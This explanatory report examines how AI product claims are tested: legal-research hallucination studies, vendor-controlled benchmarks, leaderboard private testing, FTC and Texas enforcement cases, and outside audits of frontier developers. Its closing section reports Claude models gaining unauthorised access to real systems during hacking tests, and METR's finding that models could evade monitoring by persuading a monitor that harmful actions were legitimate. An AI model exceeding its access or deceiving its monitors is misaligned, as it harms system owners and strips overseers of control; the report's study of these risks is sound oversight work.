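LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both launched tools that answer legal questions in plain English. Lawyers had already got into trouble for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, or "hallucinated", so both companies stressed that their tools were safer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database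 for relevant cases and statutes, then has a language model write an answer from them. Neither company published evidence for its claim.

### Error rates for three legal tools

In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these tools. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which had to answer without searching a database. The team, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions in advance, so it could not pick ones that it knew the tools would fail. There were four kinds:

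- 80 general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams
- 70 about law that differs between courts or had recently changed
- 22 that contained a false premise
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted a response as incomplete if it was a refusal or if it was correct but lacked citations for key points.

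This definition is much broader than the one behind LexisNexis's promise. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case exists. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

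The table gives their results. The last column leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI appears to hallucinate as rarely as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no complete answer. Of its 74 complete answers, 34 contained a hallucination. Among complete answers, neither Thomson Reuters tool was clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

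These figures describe products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool just after the tests. They also don't show how often lawyers encountered errors in everyday use, because the researchers chose hard questions to find out whether the problem had been solved. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a false statement. Grading also took some judgement, and a fourth person who checked 48 responses agreed with the original verdict on 85% of them. These limitations don't justify the marketing claims, since even the lowest rate in the table is about one response in six.

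### Three refused requests

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's how-to guides and articles for lawyers.

Critics called this comparison unfair, the legal technology site LawNext reported. Lexis+ AI could search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI could not. The "nearly zero" remark had also been about Westlaw's tool, and in context it referred to made-up cases and statutes. One of the study's examples was a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, though she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected it.

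Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used its product for something it was not designed to do. LexisNexis said its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations, and that the researchers had never contacted it. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, replied that the refusals illustrated the study's main point, that the market lacks transparency.

Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access only after the first version of the study was public. The critics were right that Westlaw's tool was more useful, since it answered 42% of questions accurately, against 20% for Ask Practical Law AI. But it also hallucinated on 33% of them, about twice as often as either of the other legal tools. The company's earlier refusal had kept this rate, the highest among the legal tools, out of the first version.

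### A benchmark that vendors could leave

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, took a more cooperative approach in a February 2025 report, testing products only with their makers' approval. Law firms supplied questions and reference answers for seven tasks. Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw from any of them before publication. Vals gave the same work to lawyers who did not know they were part of a study. Scores are percentages.

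| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey | Oliver (Vecflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | 71 | 73 | 69 | 75 | 64 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70 | 90 | 73 | 95 | 74 |
| Summarising | 50 | 77 | 59 | 72 | 62 |
| Reviewing and amending contracts | 80 | not entered | 54 | 65 | not entered |
| Analysing court transcripts | 54 | not entered | 65 | 78 | not entered |
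| Compiling chronologies | 80 | 78 | withdrew | 80 | 67 |
| Searching company filings | 70 | not entered | not entered | withdrew | 55 |

The missing scores are mostly in the tasks where AI did worst. Lawyers beat every product at amending contracts and searching company filings, and those two tasks have only three of a possible eight product scores, compared with 17 of 20 for the other five tasks. Some vendors may have skipped tasks because they had no suitable feature, but that cannot explain why Harvey withdrew from a task it had already entered.

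Entering fewer tasks also improved a product's average. CoCounsel had the highest average in the study, 79.5% over four tasks, while Harvey averaged about 77% over six. Harvey averaged 80.6% on the four tasks that both entered. Vals warns that the vendors' averages aren't comparable. It was less careful when it praised Oliver as the only product to come near human performance at searching company filings, because no other product had a published score on that task.

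LexisNexis took part in three tasks but withdrew from all of them after Vals had written the report. It stayed in only for legal research, which Vals had decided to cover separately. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the legal research report released in October, did not include LexisNexis either. Vals had therefore tested one of the two largest vendors but published no scores for it.

Thomson Reuters and vLex were also absent from the October report, which covered ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis gave no reason. A spokesperson for vLex, which had agreed to take part and then withdrew, said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) mentions complaints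 that results are out of date by the time they appear, which in this case was three months after testing. It also suggests that big brands have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only one percentage point.

The complaint about delay is reasonable, but the vendors that stayed in faced the same delay. The suggestion about big brands seems more persuasive. Most law firms already know LexisNexis and Westlaw, so a good score would bring those companies few new customers, while a small vendor has much to gain. Alexi (2025) announced its results on the day the report was published and noted that many well-known companies had chosen not to participate.

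In February, Vals named the vendors that had withdrawn and the tasks they had withdrawn from, so buyers could judge the withdrawals for themselves. The October report says only that vendors that had signed up for legal research chose not to be included, so readers had to learn from journalists that vLex had pulled out.

Vals also has at least one customer among the vendors in each report. It discloses this but does not name them. The February report has a page of highlights for each product, including the advice that firms "will see value in adopting Harvey".

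### What the comparison with lawyers measured

All four AI products in the October report beat the lawyers, scoring 74% to 78% overall against the lawyers' 69%, and 78% to 81% on accuracy against 71%. The grading was better than in February, when an AI model marked the answers and Vals rechecked only the failing marks, which can raise scores but not lower them. In October, at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had written it.

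Vals gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor factual errors could still earn two. An accuracy score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of answers were free of errors. Magesh and colleagues would have counted an answer with minor factual errors as a hallucination, so the Vals scores can't show whether legal tools had become more reliable since 2024.

The scoring also favoured long answers. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave a brief answer that left out most of the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored at least 80%. Overall, the lawyers had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, and a supervising partner might prefer an incomplete answer to a wrong one. But the AI products were much faster than the lawyers, who spent about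 23 minutes on each question.

The lawyers did better when a question depended on professional context. One such question was about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers realised that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

### Testing the vendors' objection to generic tests

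Vendors often argue, with some justification, that general tests are a poor measure of specialised products. Ask Practical Law AI was unsuited to many of the Stanford and Yale team's questions, and Vals tested Harvey's general assistant on amending contracts, although Harvey has a separate feature for reviewing marked-up contracts. Vals acknowledges that its October test, which allowed no follow-up questions, did not reflect how lawyers do research.

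Alexander (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*. Alexander, who oversees CoCounsel's reliability at Thomson Reuters, says that legal work has many connected steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A test made of short, separate questions will miss this. Thomson Reuters therefore built its own benchmark, CoCoBench, from hundreds of tasks written by lawyers. In one, a client has just received an antitrust complaint, and the AI has to research the claims and write a memo about possible defences.

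Thomson Reuters published results for CoCounsel in August. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that CoCounsel finished each of 50 tasks in under eight minutes, while a lawyer would need an estimated six hours on average. Experienced lawyers preferred CoCounsel's answer to the expert-written model answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

That result is impressive if the lawyers judged fairly, but Alexander does not say whether they knew which answer came from CoCounsel. On the other 60% or so, CoCounsel's answer could have been as good as the expert's or seriously wrong, and a buyer would want to know which. Alexander also claims that differences between products become clearer on realistic work, but gives no scores for any other product.

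CoCoBench adopts one idea from the Stanford and Yale study by checking whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. Alexander now writes that a real case cited for the wrong point can be more dangerous than an invented one. In 2024, by contrast, a Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws.

Thomson, a language model that Thomson Reuters developed for professional work, provided a better test of the case for specialised products. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, said that it was competitive with the strongest general models. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reported that Thomson came top in three of seven comparisons, but that the company had run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode. This probably lowered GPT-5.5's scores. Hron,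 the company's chief technology officer, said that the reasoning tests had not finished in time and that he did not expect them to change the results dramatically.

In a separate test with 53 research questions, Thomson beat general models, but it could search Westlaw while they had only the open web. When LawNext asked how the other models did with the same content, Hron said the company had tried this with four models, which scored between 0.81 and 0.91. Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one general model did better. This suggests that much of Thomson's lead came from access to Westlaw, although CoCounsel, the finished product, may still have an advantage because the test used a simpler setup.

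The October Vals report supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products on average, but scored six points lower for the quality of its sources. Specialised products may well warrant specialised tests, but a fair test would also give general models the same tasks and documents. It would help if someone other than the vendor ran it. GC AI, another vendor, used its own benchmark, *In-House Legal Bench*, and reported that its product beat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category of legal task.

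Thomson Reuters says academic partners are now testing Thomson independently. Vals's more recent legal tests have covered general models. In November 2026, Vals reported on how well 23 of them could guide people with civil legal problems, and found they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referring users to local services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*.

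### Private entries on a public leaderboard

General models are easier to test because anyone can buy access to most of them, but their developers can still influence which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and developers often quote their rank when they launch a model.

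Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors too high on average, compared with 1.16 for the best of five tests in the earlier example. If the standard error were ten rating points, the gain would be about 20 points. A 20-point gain corresponds to winning only 53% of votes against an equally good model, but it could move a model past several close rivals.

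Large developers also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. In one experiment, training a model on such data improved its result on a related test by up to 112%. A developer can use the data to learn what the site's voters like, which may not be what its customers need.

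LMArena, which ran the site, rejected the charge of unfairness. It said that any developer could submit more models, its policy on private testing was public, and the paper contained factual errors. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models that only their developers could use. Singh and many co-authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

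LMArena's position has some merit. A developer that tests many variants may find one that people really do prefer, and votes cast after its release will gradually correct for luck. But a high rank matters most at launch, before many of those votes have come in. The site could have published how many variants each developer had tested without revealing their scores, so that readers could judge how much to discount the result. Singh and colleagues went further and proposed limiting the number of private variants and banning the withdrawal of scores.

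### The case for a public legal benchmark

Magesh and colleagues conclude that law needs public benchmarks run by professional organisations or other third parties. Lawyers have a duty to understand the risks of the tools they use, but vendors don't publish the information this requires. Large firms can test products themselves. Paul Weiss, which has more than $2 billion in annual revenue, tested Harvey but did not publish its results. Small firms and legal aid offices can't afford such tests, and Ho told LawNext that academics should not have to do the testing alone.

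Magesh and colleagues give the example of NIST, which tests face recognition software. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers have not seen and publishes the results. They contrast this with audits led by vendors of face recognition and hiring software, which missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

The questions in a legal benchmark would be harder to keep from the companies being tested. NIST can run an algorithm on its own computers, but a legal research tool usually runs on the vendor's, so the vendor receives every test question. It could then correct its answers to those questions without improving the product in general. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions unpublished to stop models from memorising them, but they had already entered all 202 into the vendors' products. A benchmark meant for repeated use would need new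 questions each round.

Vendors could also influence what counts as an error. After the first version of the study, Thomson Reuters said benchmarks and definitions should be "established in partnership with those working in the industry". Vendors know how their products are meant to work, and consulting them might have prevented the dispute over Ask Practical Law AI. But if vendors had persuaded the researchers to count only invented cases as hallucinations, the answer about Judge Wilgarten would not have counted as one.

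Vals sells services to the companies it tests. Public funding would remove the need to do so, but it would not make vendors take part. NIST's face recognition tests are voluntary too. The organisers of a legal benchmark could at least publish the names of vendors that decline, and refuse to let anyone withdraw after seeing a score. Vendors might then stay away unless their customers insisted on a published result. The law firms that wrote Vals's questions are well placed to insist, since they also buy the products.

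## Enforcement files: what comes out when documents can be compelled

Thomson Reuters could turn down three requests from academics who wanted to test its product. But state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, can compel a company to hand over documents. Four cases they settled between September 2024 and August 2025 concerned how well an AI product worked. The products were hospital summaries, weapons scanners, facial recognition and a detector of AI-written text.

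None of the four cases went to trial. The companies agreed to rules for their future advertising, and no court decided whether their old claims were false, so the authorities' statements about those claims remain allegations. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law to file a complaint, as it noted when it announced the scanner case.

The FTC also doesn't have to show that a product fails, because a company needs adequate evidence for a claim before making it. The FTC's *Selling facial recognition technology or other biometric information technologies* (2024), a guidance note for businesses, warns that "Testing after the fact isn't enough." This requirement partly offsets the legal risk that can discourage vendors from looking for flaws, since a vendor that advertises its accuracy without testing is already breaking the law. But the rule covers only what a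 vendor claims, so a company that makes no claim about how its X-ray software performs on children doesn't need to test it on them.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used it, and it had written more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. These limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know how the two rates differed.

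Such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose it means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, and reviewers check *n* random summaries without finding any. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of this would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Pieces may have used a cheaper method, such as automated checks or counting the errors that doctors reported. But an automated checker can share the product's blind spots, and doctors can't report errors they don't notice.

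Texas alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have violated its law on deceptive trade practices, but it did not put forward a rate of its own. In late August 2024 the two sides filed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which the state gave up its claims in return for promises about disclosure, as Holland & Knight (2024) explain. Three other summaries of the agreement set out the main promises:

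- Pieces must define the metrics in its advertising clearly and conspicuously (Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*).
- As an alternative, it can have a third-party auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*).
- It must disclose the product's limitations and risks, and misuses that could increase the risk of harm (HIPAA Journal).

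The third promise goes further than the FTC's rule because it also covers limitations the company's advertising didn't address. The first two are weaker than they look because Pieces can choose between them. If it publishes definitions, it can keep advertising a rate that nobody outside the company has checked, although a hospital could at least try to measure the same thing. If it hires and pays an auditor itself, it recreates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform removed.

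Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which runs for five years. Pieces paid no settlement money, according to Healthcare Dive. The state's investigation led to better labeling of the rate but produced no public evidence that would let an outsider tell which side was right about it.

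### Evolv's weapons scanners

The Evolv file is far more informative. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes Express, a walk-through scanner that is supposed to tell weapons from phones and keys. Schools made up half of its business, and more than 800 had the scanners. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

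Like any detection tool, a scanner has an alarm threshold, so the first two promises conflict. According to the FTC, a school's Express scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used the knife to stab a student there. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them every morning and would probably need more staff.

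Evolv eventually disclosed some limitations to schools that already had its scanners. In 2023 it introduced a setting meant to catch more knives, and told the schools that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would rise and that the schools might need extra staff.

A judge signed the agreed order in December 2024. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing only if it already has evidence from qualified people who used methods their profession accepts. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". That condition should stop a vendor from commissioning five tests and advertising only the best one.

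The order let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Apparently, these customers were thought to have the experience or resources to judge the product for themselves. That makes sense for false alarms, because a month of use would show how often the scanner stops people over laptops and water bottles. But a pilot reveals very little about missed weapons, because few students bring weapons and nobody counts the ones that get through.

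In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the law used against Evolv does not let the FTC recover customers' money. The commissioners disagreed even about giving customers the right to cancel. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported that remedy but placed it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority, and Holyoak, another commissioner, dissented from the remedy.

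In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv disagreed with the allegations and was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which, by Ferguson's summary, alleges that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

### How Evolv shaped a third-party test

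The FTC's second charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4 runs "operational exercises", in which security experts rate a product at a real venue. It tested Express at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021, and its March 2022 report gave the product an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv advertised this as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party".

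A second, private version of the report was much less flattering. According to NBC Chicago, the university released it by mistake in response to a public records request from IPVM, a trade publication on security technology. IPVM shared it with the BBC. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that Express scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives and missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. The private version also recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

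The scanner missed the knife in 10 of 24 attempts, which is a small sample. Even if the evaluators had picked their knives at random, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 61%. The scanner missed some types every time, so the figure also depends heavily on which knives the evaluators brought. The test disproves the claim that Express detects all weapons, since one miss is enough, but it is poor evidence of the share of knives the scanner would catch at a school gate.

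Averaging hid the low score for knife detection. IPVM showed that the private version had eight separate ratings for detecting weapons, which the public version replaced with their average, 2.7. Knife detection scored 1.3, so the other seven ratings must have averaged about 2.9. The overall score of 2.84 also gave knife detection no more weight than an icon that shows whether a tablet is connected.

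IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts to reconstruct how the report took shape:

- In summer 2021 NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the rating criteria. Evolv wrote several drafts and delivered the final version the day before the test.
- In December an Evolv executive responded to NCS4's draft report by writing that "the results appear lower than expected".
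- In January 2022 Evolv listed ratings that it considered "a bit low". It then used tracked changes to delete the knife score and the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently.
- By March there had been at least 14 drafts, and the public version was less than half as long as the original.
- The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept it.

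Evolv also paid for the exercise, and two people familiar with the costs gave IPVM estimates of about $20,000. Evolv sponsored at least two lunches, which had a list price of $10,000 each. The two sides were still discussing sponsorship three weeks before the report came out. The public report did not mention the payment, the lunches or the sponsorship discussions.

NCS4 replied that Evolv never edited the report directly. It said that tracked changes were only a way to collect comments, that it kept control of the original, and that the evaluators approved any change to their own remarks. It also said it had altered no individual ratings, although it did change one that Evolv had called low to "N/A". NCS4 said the evaluators had not seen enough of that feature, but IPVM found ratings from all three of them in the first draft. NCS4 added that its reports are "not research output or a validation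 of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising.

Evolv's marketing chief, who had asked for a score to be deleted, described the company's comments as standard practice and said it had never asked for changes to the scores. Evolv's main defence was that a public list of weaknesses would be "a blueprint" for attackers. It offered the private version to customers and prospects who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

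IPVM's account is adversarial, but the two sides agree on most of the facts. NCS4 accepts that vendors approve the criteria and participate actively in the process, and Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when the BBC asked. They still disagree about whether Evolv's involvement amounted to editing, but that matters little to a school that read the public version and never saw the knife score. Evolv paid for the test, largely set its scope and had a strong influence on what NCS4 published, which are three of the five arrangements that determine whether a tester is independent. The ISO/IEC rule classifies tests by who controls them, so this was closer to a first-party test than to a third-party one.

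Security is a good reason to withhold which knives the scanner missed, as the BBC did. It doesn't explain why the public report could not give the overall score for knives, which the BBC published without telling attackers anything specific. Confidential access also helps only some of the people affected. A head teacher who signed the agreement could learn about the problem but might not be free to tell parents. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* page limits access further, to "qualified security professionals" who are directly responsible for deploying the scanner.

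The FTC alleged that Evolv failed to disclose that it had helped design the test, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and had sponsored the lunches. US endorsement rules already covered a milder case. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a drug company pays an outside organisation for research and then advertises the results. The company must disclose the payment even though the researchers designed and ran the study themselves.

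These details first came out because NCS4 belongs to a public university, which released a document by mistake. When NBC later asked for the same report, the university refused. A private laboratory would not have had to answer a public records request, and its drafts might have stayed secret unless an authority had another reason to ask for them.

### IntelliVision and Workado

IntelliVision, a San Jose company, sells facial recognition software for home security systems. It claimed its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim.

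A phrase like "one of the highest" is usually too vague to check, but this claim could be checked because NIST's public tests had ranked competing algorithms. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best as of December 2023, according to the complaint quoted in Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Face Value* reports that the FTC also alleged that error rates differed between demographic groups. No test could have supported a claim of zero bias, because a finite sample can show only that a difference is smaller than some amount.

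IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The variants may have brought the total to millions of images, but they added no new people. The final order, from January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing to support them.

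Workado advertised that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy, "across all types of text" according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, compared with the 50% that random guessing would score on an even mix of human and AI text.

The FTC said the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado had told customers that it used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector may have been good at judging student essays, in which case the 98% figure was misleading because Workado applied it to kinds of text the detector could not handle. CyberScoop reported that the order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim and to notify its customers.

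The Workado case also shows some continuity in the FTC's approach. The agency brought the Evolv and IntelliVision cases in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It proposed the Workado order in April 2025, under its new chairman, Ferguson, and approved the final version that August with the same demand for competent and reliable evidence.

What counts as such evidence is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that standards for AI are still developing and that companies will probably need information about both training and testing. The Evolv order relies on methods that professionals generally accept. That works for weapons scanners, which have standard test objects, but a maker of text detectors would struggle to find an agreed method. The order also doesn't require an outside tester, so Evolv can still rely on its own tests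 if qualified people carry them out objectively.

These remedies may not deter much. A vendor can win customers for years with an unsupported claim, and if the FTC catches it, the main consequence may be that it has to stop making the claim. Evolv paid nothing, and the customers it released from their contracts still owed any fees already due. But it must now keep its advertisements and customer complaints on file, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check what its salespeople promise.

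### Why the files cannot show how common overclaiming is

Authorities choose cases that they expect to win, so their files will consist almost entirely of bad claims, however honest the rest of the market is. Suppose 1,000 vendors advertise an accuracy figure and an agency has enough staff for three cases a year. It will bring three cases whether 50 or 500 of the vendors lack evidence, so a buyer couldn't use the number of cases, or how bad they look, to estimate how common unsupported claims are.

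The selection also favours claims that the FTC can challenge with evidence produced outside the company. BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story* reports that the action against Evolv followed the BBC's investigations. NIST had already tested IntelliVision's software, and the complaint against Workado cited independent tests. A product that nobody has tested is much less likely to attract a case, even if its claims are worse.

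Precise claims are also easier to attack than vague ones. Texas could question a rate of 1 per 100,000, but would have had a harder time challenging "highly accurate". If such cases convince vendors that publishing numbers is dangerous, enforcement could leave buyers with less information. Duties to disclose limitations, like the one Pieces accepted, reduce this risk because a vendor can't avoid them by making vague claims.

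A random sample would show how common unsupported claims are. US law allows the FTC to demand information from companies for a study without suspecting them of anything. It could pick 100 AI accuracy claims at random and ask each vendor for the evidence it held on the day it made the claim. If 30 claims lacked adequate evidence, the share in the whole market would probably be between about 21% and 39%. The hard part would be deciding what counts as adequate, since the FTC would need people who can judge tests of both sepsis models and text detectors.

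## Outside assessments of frontier AI developers

The FTC can demand the evidence behind an advertisement, but outsiders who assess frontier developers usually see a company's evidence only when the company invites them to. The claims they assess are also harder to check than an error rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Nobody can test that claim by counting past catastrophes, so readers have to judge a long argument, and Anthropic keeps some of the evidence for it confidential.

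The best-documented assessments come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and investigated a serious incident at OpenAI.

### Three reasons to bring in an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts its members' practices into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun the developer's tests, ask whether a test of biology knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon, or check whether the results support the conclusion that a model is safe. Rerunning tests is most useful when a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous capability. But confirmation may miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

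An assessor who tests robustness chooses the methods and may attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would. Supplementation means giving the developer skills or staff it lacks, for example to design tests in a specialised field.

The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims, so a developer that has had only this kind of help has not had its claims checked. Outside help can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

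According to the Forum, simple confirmation may be enough for models that are far from any dangerous threshold. That saves scarce assessors for riskier models. But the developer's own tests determine how far from a threshold a model appears to be, so a developer that underestimates its model's risk will probably also request too little outside checking.

### Levels of assurance and rules on conflicts

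*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
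| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Auditors take less and less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits in early 2026 therefore depended on the company being honest. Because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, the paper recommends that each finding state the assumptions behind it and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

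The paper's rules on conflicts of interest would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

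Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which both carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in greater demand for audits. Their proposed rules would restrict their own employers too.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assesses the August report's chapter on misalignment. In the Forum's terms, this was mainly confirmation. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions.

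Other reviewers have received more information. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months on the chemical and biological sections of an earlier Anthropic report. The group received 110 extra pages of material and answers to more than 70 questions.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment combines four claims. The company says its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do harm unnoticed. It also says that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe and pervasive kind, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. One of these claims could be wrong without disaster if the others held.

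METR agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, summarises METR's main objections:

- Anthropic's test of covert capabilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. It left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which later incidents demonstrated.
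- Some of those incidents involved severe misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts. Anthropic had argued that this was unlikely, so the incidents cast doubt on its reasoning.
- If the risk had been high, the report's methods might not have revealed it.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk is low matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, it has to be reassessed for each new model.

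Anthropic had disclosed some of these weaknesses in its report, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believed and that some misalignment might be harder to find than it expected. METR added an assessment of how much these limitations weakened the conclusion.

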